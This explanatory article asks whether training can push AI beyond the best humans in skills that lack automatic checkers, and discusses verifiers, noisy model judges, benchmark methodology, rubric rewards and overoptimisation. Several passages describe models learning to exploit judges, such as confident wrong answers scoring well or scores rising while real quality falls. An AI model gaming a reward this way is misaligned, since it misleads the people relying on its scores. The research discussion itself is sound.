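# Whether AI can be trained past human level in skills that cannot be checked automatically

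## What the human-data ceiling is and why automatic checking matters

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of human writing, which is called pre-training, and in later stages reward it for outputs that do well on some measure. Models built this way have passed the best humans most clearly in mathematics and programming, where another program can check whether an answer is right. Forecasting, persuasion, strategy, research judgment and long-horizon planning usually can't be checked this way, and researchers disagree about whether training can take a model beyond the best people in these skills.

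The usual reason for doubt is the *human-data ceiling*, the supposed limit that keeps a model from becoming more skilled than the people whose data it learned from. Mathematics and code seem to escape this limit because they have a *verifier*, a procedure that automatically and reliably checks whether an output is correct.

### Why learning from people suggests a ceiling

In pre-training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure does not reward truth or skill as such. If seven in ten writers make the same mistake at some point in a text, the best prediction there gives the mistake a probability of 70%.

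*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this worry in a proof. Suppose several experts supply the training examples, and each is equally likely to have answered any given question. A model that fits the data perfectly gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts gave it. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' expected scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. More data does not help, because the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

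The proof covers only models that sample answers in proportion to their probabilities. A model that always gives its most probable answer is in effect taking a majority vote among the experts, which removes mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves those that everybody makes. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on records of human games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. Models trained with a cut-off of 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500. A model with a cut-off of 1500 did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from, by learning which expert to follow on which question and by combining knowledge that no single expert had.

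Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can write a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, just by multiplying, but a program that predicts the factors from the product has to factor the number. So the pre-training objective has no cap at human level. It would reward a model for learning to factor, but a model can read any number of such lists without learning how.

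### Trying many outputs and keeping the best

Suppose a model only occasionally gives a good answer, but a check can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In search, the model produces many outputs and the check picks one, without changing the model. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the model, making it more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Neither method requires that a person could have produced the output it selects or rewards.

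The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argued that training on human worked solutions caps a model at the level of those solutions, so the company left them out. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a simple program compared each final answer with the known one or ran the code against test cases. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

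*Tulu 3* (2024) named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It keeps the standard set-up for training on human preferences but replaces the learned scoring model with a verification function.

The AI researcher Jason Wei drew a general rule from such results in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. According to "verifier's law", developers can train AI to do a task more easily the easier its solutions are to check, and every task that is both solvable and easy to verify will fall to AI. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

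- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

A sudoku has nearly all of these properties. A new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

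The law is a rule of thumb, and part of the evidence for it is weak. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so AI's record on them is poor evidence that training fails on such tasks.

The law has held up very well for skills that are easy to check. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that a model trained with a long run of RL scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check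 every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test".

### Three different limits

A model said to have hit a ceiling may be limited by the skill in its training data, the accuracy of its reward, or how much room the task leaves for improvement. These limits have different remedies, so it matters which one is meant.

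**The skill in the training data** limits RL because it sets the model's starting point. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for signs of this limit using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. RLVR-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model. After RL, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got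 wrong, but the original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

Others read such results less pessimistically. Pass@k counts a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is bad, and Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR favours correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. However, Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest problems in one set by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had answered. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) extended the range of problems a model could solve. In each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions, and then ran ordinary RL. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the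 base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But the method needs a teacher's solutions, and beyond the human level there may be no teacher.

Even on the pessimistic reading, this limit differs from the human-data ceiling as people usually describe it. It depends on what the model can get right once in a few hundred attempts, and the best human might not be able to do the same.

**The headroom of a task** is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, because careful people already play perfectly. A model that scores 97% on a test can gain at most three more points on it, however able the model is. If a model levels off near the best humans, the reason may be that the task leaves little room for improvement, rather than a problem with the model's data or reward. This could happen in forecasting, because chance partly determines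 outcomes.

When **the reward is perfectly accurate**, as with a perfect verifier, a model succeeds if any of its tries is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the model succeeds about 88% of the time.

A judge that replaces the verifier might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 100 tries, 10 are right, and the judge accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so 9 of the 27 accepted answers are right, or one in three. More tries produce more accepted answers, but the share that is right stays the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact formula for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. The chance of success is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts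 anything at all. For this example, the formula gives these results:

| Tries | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% |

The cap depends mostly on how many wrong answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepted every right answer but still accepted 20% of wrong ones, the cap would rise only from 33% to 36%. If it accepted right answers at its original rate but only 2% of wrong ones, the cap would be 83%. The cap also drops as problems get harder. When only one try in a hundred is right, about 4% of the answers the original judge accepts are right, whereas a model with a perfect verifier would still find a right answer 95% of the time if given 300 tries. This is a problem for using search to produce superhuman work, where good outputs are likely to be rare.

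Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same cap in practice with programming problems whose tests missed some bugs. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so in many cases a weak model with unlimited tries could not match a strong model's single try. They name proof checkers as the exception, because any proof that passes is correct and extra tries only use more computing time.

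The assumption that tries are independent also fails in real systems. Iyengar found that one small model solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within 10 tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved about a third of the problems. Judging errors also overlap. On one mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight *model judges* (AI models that score another model's outputs), so a second judge often makes the same mistake as the first.

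The cap of one in three applies to search, but training can behave differently. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed RL with an unreliable check and found that the result depends on the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. In the example, that is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. When the difference is positive, right answers earn more on average, so each update shifts the model towards them. In the paper's idealised analysis, accuracy then rises to 100%, and noise only slows the rise. When the difference is negative, training makes the model worse. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, training switched from helping to harming at zero, as predicted.

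That result assumes the judge's errors are random. Suppose instead that the judge accepts every wrong answer with a confident tone and rejects all other wrong answers, and that the confident ones make up 20% of wrong answers. Its average error rates would be unchanged, but it would accept confident wrong answers more often than right ones (100% against 90%), so training should favour the confident wrong answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors in controlled experiments and found that they could delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the type of error.

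Even the checks used for code have errors of this sort. Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time it appears. The paper cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang then trained matching copies of a small model on a weak test suite and on a much more thorough one. After 400 steps, the copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems. So a check that passes some wrong programs need not ruin training, at least in short runs with small models that don't search for its errors.

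### Four kinds of feedback

"No automatic verifier" covers at least three different conditions, which are easiest to see if we sort feedback by what determines the score.

An *exact check* uses a fixed rule to decide whether an answer is correct. For example, Lean accepts or rejects a proof without relying on anyone's opinion. Test suites for code are also exact checks, with the reservation above.

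A *delayed outcome* checks an answer against what later happens in the world. For example, a model gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a bill by June, and in June the result is known. There is an objective truth and no judge to flatter, so the main problem on Wei's list is that checking is slow. The results are also noisy. A single event is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right number, so a developer needs a great many of them.

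One example of a *measured human reaction* is how much people's agreement with a statement changes after they talk to the model. This is a real measurement, but it takes people's time. How well it works as a reward depends on the skill being trained. It measures persuasion directly, but for sound advice it is only a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the quality someone cares about, and a model can raise it by giving advice that is convincing but not sound.

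A *judge's opinion* is the mark that an expert reviewer or a model judge gives to a research proposal. Model judges are much faster than the other two substitutes, since a developer can run thousands at once. But nothing outside the judge settles whether its mark is right. The judge's error rates were known in the worked example, but they are hard even to measure for a research proposal. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned scoring models for its reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them. For general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage, because it had found that more steps could produce high scores without matching quality. Some developers also use a model's confidence in its own answer as a reward, which belongs in this group because the model is judging itself. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey all these sources of reward in *Scaling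 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

Developers already combine different ways of scoring a model's work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a single training pipeline that uses rule-based checks for mathematics, execution for code and a learned model's scores for other work. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, law and business among the areas that rule-based checking does not naturally reach. Even among these fields, doctors can eventually measure the outcome of a treatment, while the quality of a legal argument may always be a matter of opinion.

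Some of the substitutes depend on the evaluator's skill and others don't, and for the human-data ceiling this difference matters more than speed or cost. An election result can grade a forecaster who is better than every human forecaster, and a shift in opinion can grade a persuader who is better than every human persuader, because neither measurement requires anyone to understand how the model did it. A judge has to recognise good work in order to reward it, so judging is the only substitute in which the evaluator's skill may limit the model's.

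## How to tell whether an AI has passed the human level

Even when a skill has a clear score, a claim that an AI is superhuman depends on how the evaluator set up the comparison. The evaluator has to choose which people the AI must beat, test both sides under the same conditions, choose a score, keep the answers away from the AI, and use enough cases to separate skill from luck. A mistake in any of these can make an AI look superhuman when it isn't, or hide the fact that it is.

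### Choosing the people

The *human baseline* is the person or people an evaluator compares the AI with, including their resources and incentives. It could be average members of the public, typical experts, the best individual, a team, or experts with tools. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander rated forecasters on a rough scale with a perfect score of 100, partly by guesswork. He gave the average person 0, a crowd's combined forecast 25, professional superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) 35, and the best team between 40 and 50. He put the best AI forecaster at about 30, so whether it was superhuman depended on the baseline.

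The human-data ceiling is the level of the best people. A model can beat the average person by copying the best people in its training data, so doing so is little evidence that it has passed the ceiling.

If 100 equally skilled people take a short test, one of them will get the top score by luck, and that score will overstate the person's skill. An evaluator comparing an AI with the best individual should therefore pick that person using one set of cases and run the comparison on another.

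Comparing one model with a team of people may be unfair. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters. The median is harder to beat than one superforecaster's forecast because it cancels out some individual errors. It is still the right test if the claim is about the best forecasts people can make together, and a developer can pool several models' forecasts in the same way.

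### Matching the conditions

Whether an AI outscores people can depend on the conditions under which the people are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people the same 960 questions about pictures under different conditions and compared their scores with those of 20 AI models. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Yet of 101 reports that introduced picture-question benchmarks, 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people.

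Poor equipment can also lower people's scores. On V\*, a test of small details in large pictures, people in the same study scored at most 61%, while the published human score is 99%. One likely reason for the gap is that people in the study couldn't zoom in, though the two tests differed in other ways too.

The AI and the humans it is compared with also need the same information. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. A program that copied the price would look like a good forecaster. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. On such questions, the market price is a better baseline than an uninformed person.

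The conditions of a test also include its cost and how much human help the AI received. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google also hadn't said how many attempts the project took or what it counted as human intervention. Without these facts, nobody can work out what a programmer would have achieved with the same resources.

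*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the evaluators recruited them and how their test differed from the AI's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) also recommends publishing each person's answers, so that readers can calculate the best person's score as well as the average.

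### Choosing the score and keeping the answers secret

Some skills, such as forecasting, have no natural scale. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Evaluators can only rank forecasters against one another on the same questions, and the choice of questions can decide the winner. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's market questions include ones like whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. An AI could do well on these by consulting climate records and still be poor at judging a new political crisis. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the two skills do differ.

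An evaluator of persuasion might measure whether people say they agree, whether they still agree a month later, or whether they act accordingly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI can persuade people in conversation but that gaining meaningful influence in the real world may be harder. An AI could therefore be superhuman at getting people to say they agree but no better than an ordinary person at getting them to act.

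An AI that has already seen the answers may score well from memory. The risk is greatest in backtesting, where the evaluator asks about events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions several claims that models match superforecasters, partly because many of the studies report that information about the outcomes may have leaked. Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes this problem. For other tasks, the evaluator can search for copied work. Google did not report doing this for its operating system, although public examples of simple operating systems are easy to find.

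### Testing enough cases

Suppose an AI and a human expert each handle the same cases and get a score out of 100 on each. The AI is truly 2 points better on average, but the difference between their scores varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the edge, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed, which in this simple situation is

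n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² = 7.84 × 100 = 784.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the edge, halving the edge quadruples the number of cases. Detecting a 4-point edge would take 196 cases, and a 1-point edge 3,136.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten questions about the same election are not, because one surprise can decide all of them. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the true margin of error was about three times what the usual calculation gave. An evaluator would need about nine times as many such questions to compensate. Giving the AI and the people the same cases reduces the margin of error on the difference between their scores, because a hard case tends to lower both.

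If researchers test many systems, some may appear to pass the human level by luck. If 527 forecasters had no real edge, and each had a 5% chance of seeming to have one, about 26 would appear superior. Dominus therefore required stronger evidence from each forecaster than a single test would need.

**A result of "no significant difference" does not show that two sides are equal.** If the evaluator in the example tests only 100 cases, the chance of detecting the AI's 2-point edge falls to about 17%. The other 83% of the time, the evaluator will find no significant difference even though the AI is better. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by reporting the smallest effect its tests could reliably detect.

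To show that an AI and an expert are roughly equal, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then rule out differences of that size. Suppose both get the same average score. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference extends about 3.9 points in either direction. With 784 cases, it extends only 1.4 points, which is enough to rule out a 2-point difference.

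It is easy to mistake the lack of a statistically significant difference for equality, even with real results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a late-2024 tournament in which AI bots scored 8.9 points below professional forecasters. The difference was not significant, because the interval ran from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead, but in most of that range the professionals are well ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, calls several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.41. Those data are compatible with equality, but they may also be compatible with a modest gap. The institute also had to extrapolate to compare newer systems with the superforecasters, whose predictions it had last collected in 2024.

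### Strength, effort, speed and breadth

"Superhuman" can refer to several things. *Strength* is how good the system's work is, *effort* is how much money and computing it uses, *speed* is how long it takes, and *breadth* is the range of cases it can handle. A system can be far ahead of people on one and behind on another.

In 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are mostly easy for people. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, so it did well on strength but very badly on effort. A model that writes an average legal memo in ten seconds has the opposite profile. A chess program can beat every human player and still be useless at a game with slightly different rules. Breadth can also vary within a single test. Every model in Kang and colleagues' study, including those that scored lower than people on average, correctly answered at least 32 questions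 that most people got wrong.

The human-data ceiling is a claim about strength, so evaluators need to separate strength from other advantages, such as speed. In persuasion, they can limit the AI's speed and see how much of its advantage remains. Strength and speed are harder to separate where a verifier exists, because a fast system can make more attempts and use the verifier to pick the best one.

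### How much room is left above the best people

Some researchers expect AI to stop near the human level in certain skills because people are already close to the best possible performance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about two skills. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Their baseline for forecasting is demanding because it includes teams of people with simple automated tools.

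Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main limit on human ability is speed. This explains why computers dominate chess, but they think few real-world tasks need rapid calculation. Many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the events are partly random. For example, nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time. They think trained people are already close to the equivalent limit in forecasting and persuasion.

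The prediction includes the condition about self-interest because earlier tests of persuasion asked people to give up little or nothing. Some tests asked whether people believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. The condition makes the prediction more relevant to dangerous persuasion but harder to test, since an ethical experiment can't try to talk people into serious harm.

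Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their predictions need to be more precise. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor *calibration* in forecasting (giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen). They defended their general view of AI again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and Narayanan discussed it in October 2026 on the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

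The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think humans have already reached that limit. The best forecasters were once professional pundits, then individual superforecasters, then teams with better tools. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the current best for the limit. Evolution also did not select people for accurately forecasting world events, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the limit.

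This is a good reason not to treat the human record as the maximum, but it doesn't show how much higher the maximum is. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left to improve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives an example from a field that had a lot of room. People's methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. But a protein's shape is much less random than an election, so the example is better evidence against the claim that people fall short only on speed than against the claim about irreducible error.

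*AI is Not Normal Technology* also says that evidence is already falsifying both predictions, but the evidence it gives does not meet their terms. It cites models that beat the median member of the public at forecasting, while the predictions concern trained people. It also cites an experiment in which a model usually beat people in one-on-one debates, but winning a debate does not require anyone to act against their own interest. The essay makes a stronger case against Narayanan and Kapoor's wider claim that AI is not meaningfully more intelligent than people using AI. With that baseline, any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people, so the AI can hardly ever come out ahead.

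Alexander tried to estimate how much better forecasting could get. Daniel Reeves, who expects little improvement, points to a 2010 study he co-wrote in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. He then made three guesses at how good the best possible forecaster would be, each assuming that AI's gain over people would match some earlier advance. He based one guess on chess, where people could once beat the best program with a one-pawn handicap and now need the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns.

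Suppose a prediction market gives 50% to an event that will happen. Alexander's three ideal forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, though these numbers are speculative. Two people who agreed on how much room there is to improve could still disagree about whether AI "meaningfully" outperforms humans. Alexander would find even a 4-point improvement exciting, while someone else might call it negligible. Anyone who wants to settle the prediction should set the required margin before seeing the results.

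### Results that would count for or against a ceiling

A single sound result above the best human baseline shows that AI is not limited to that level. Showing that a limit exists is harder, because a later model might succeed where one has failed. Better evidence would be several generations of models that keep improving at other skills but level off at this one, on a test where higher scores are still possible.

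| Skill | Human baseline | Result against a ceiling | Result for a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | A team of superforecasters with simple tools, answering the same new questions on the same day | AI beats the team by a margin fixed in advance, over hundreds of independent geopolitical questions | New models stop improving near the team's accuracy |
| Persuasion | The best professional persuaders, with equal time and equal knowledge of the listener | AI gets more people to take an action that costs them something | New models persuade no more people than the best professionals do |
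| Strategy | Leading experts with the same information and resources | AI wins more often across many unfamiliar contests | New models stop gaining on the experts, even with more time to think |
| Research judgment | Leading researchers choosing experiments on the same budget | AI's choices lead to more valuable findings when reviewers don't know who chose | New models choose no better than the researchers |
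| Long-horizon planning | Experienced teams with the same staff and money | AI gets better results across many projects lasting months or years | AI's advantage on short projects disappears on long ones, in every new generation |

If AI levels off near the best people, the cause could be the limits of human data or a lack of room for improvement. Developers could test which by changing what the model learns from. If a model trained on how events turned out beats an otherwise similar one trained on human forecasts, the human data was limiting the second model. If very different systems all level off at the same point, the task probably has little room for improvement. Evaluators can also average the AI's forecasts with those of the human team. If the average is clearly more accurate than either, neither had reached the limit. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, because the AI and the team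 may make the same mistakes.

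## Training against a model judge

A short story or a research plan has no answer key, and later events often don't show how good it was, so developers usually have a model judge it instead. They have used model judges to train models in creative writing, health advice and mathematical proof, and a model trained this way beat the best human score in one proof-writing competition. The main danger is *overoptimisation*, in which the judge's scores keep rising while the real quality of the work falls.

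### The method and three kinds of judge

Training against a model judge takes five steps:

1. Developers ask people which of two outputs is better, or write down criteria for a good output.
2. They build a judge, either by training a model on people's choices or by giving an existing model the criteria.
3. The model in training writes several outputs for the same request, often 8 or 16.
4. The judge scores each output.
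5. RL updates the model from the group's scores, just as in RLVR.

Developers repeat the last three steps hundreds of times. Since only the judge is different, the result depends on how closely its score tracks quality.

A *preference model* learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs and gives any new output a single score. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If A leads by one point, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%, and if it leads by three points, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. A preference model can pick up tastes that people can't put into words, and it scores outputs quickly. But nobody can tell from the score why an output did well, and the model may have learned a shortcut, such as favouring the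 longer answer.

A rubric reward comes from a written list of criteria. A model judge decides which criteria an output meets, and the reward is the share of the available points that the output earns. People can read the list and correct it without collecting new comparisons. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to school assessment, where a rubric tells markers what to look for.

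But a bad rubric can make a judge worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with criteria that a model had written from the question alone, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 73.3% after the researchers had a model split broad criteria into narrower ones and removed those that overlapped or favoured worse answers.

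*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another problem with adding up points, which is that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for telling the user to call an ambulance and one point for each of five minor details. An answer that includes all the details but doesn't mention an ambulance gets half marks, the same as an answer that says only to call an ambulance. The paper's remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

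In *pairwise comparison*, a reasoning model works out how two outputs differ and picks the better one. An output's reward can then be the share of its comparisons that it wins. The judge doesn't need a consistent scale, and it can separate outputs that would all get high marks. However, comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 8 outputs make 28 pairs. Some developers compare just one output with each of the others, which takes only 7 comparisons. Pairwise comparison also can't show whether the better of two outputs is good.

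*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three kinds of judge by training the same model on the same data and changing only the reward. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a preference model, 69.4 with a rubric reward and 71.3 with pairwise comparison on criteria that the judge wrote for each pair. This favours pairwise comparison, but nearly three quarters of its gain over the preference model came from one benchmark, and the preference model did slightly better on another. The paper compared the trained models only with one another, not with people.

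### What recent experiments compared

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. This relies on the *generation-verification gap*, the amount by which judging an output is easier than producing one of the same quality. To check that the gap existed, they had the model write several stories and choose its favourite. A stronger model usually preferred the favourite to a single story written without selection, and its preference grew with the number of stories to choose from. (Whether a judge can recognise work better than anything it could write is a harder question.)

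When the researchers trained the model on one fixed criterion, such as a coherent plot, it kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around step 100. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. But the starting model was weak, with only 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Even after training, it won only 40% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family that had not had this training, so the training helped less than doubling the model's size would have. Motwani and colleagues did not compare the trained model's stories with those of skilled human writers.

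They also tried the method on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. It raised the starting model's score by 14.6%, while ordinary training on a fixed rubric raised it by 8.3%. On a subset whose criteria several doctors had confirmed, the improvements were 25.4% and 7.5%. No doctors answered the same questions for comparison.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a method that trains the judge too. One model writes criteria and another, the judge, applies them. The researchers first reward the judge for picking the answer that people preferred, then reward the criteria-writing model for criteria that lead the judge to that answer, and repeat. The resulting system averaged 74.8 across tests of judging, against 70.1 for an earlier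 system whose two parts learned separately. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with it raised that model's average score on instruction-following and preference benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4, while training with a rival reasoning judge raised it to 52.3. The researchers compared the trained model only with the starting model and with models trained using other judges.

The choice of judge can matter as much as whether to train at all. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with the same rubrics but five different judges. The starting model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained copies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst. This study had no human comparison either.

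### Written proofs as a test case

These experiments didn't compare the models with skilled people, so they can't show whether training against a judge can take a model past human level. Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are a better test, because experts can check both the proofs and the judge's verdicts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a judge for such proofs, though unlike Lean, it can make mistakes.

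Mathematicians first marked a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The judge was trained to predict these marks, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and the expert's. It could therefore get full reward for giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it cited faults that did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second judge, also on expert marks, to check whether the faults were real. Once the second judge's score counted towards the first judge's reward, the average quality of the first judge's criticism, as scored by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

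The proof-writing model then earned rewards for proofs that the judge marked highly, and smaller ones for assessing its own proofs accurately. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the judge needed new training examples. To make these, Shao and colleagues ran the judge many times on each new proof and had the second judge check every fault it reported. A proof got a low mark if enough runs found faults that the second judge confirmed, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all marking by experts.

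For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, judged each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the proofs it rated highest. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The judge agreed well with the experts. Proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and when a proof fell short, the model could usually identify its errors.

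So a reward from a model judge doesn't necessarily limit a model to the level of the people it is compared with. But the contestants were students working for a few hours, not the best mathematicians with unlimited time. Proofs also suit a model judge unusually well. Experts mostly agree on what counts as an error, and a judge that finds one can point to the faulty step for another judge to check, so more judging finds more errors. A research proposal, by contrast, can be weak without any step being demonstrably wrong.

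### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises too hard against a preference model. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a large preference model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller preference models on its choices and used those as judges.

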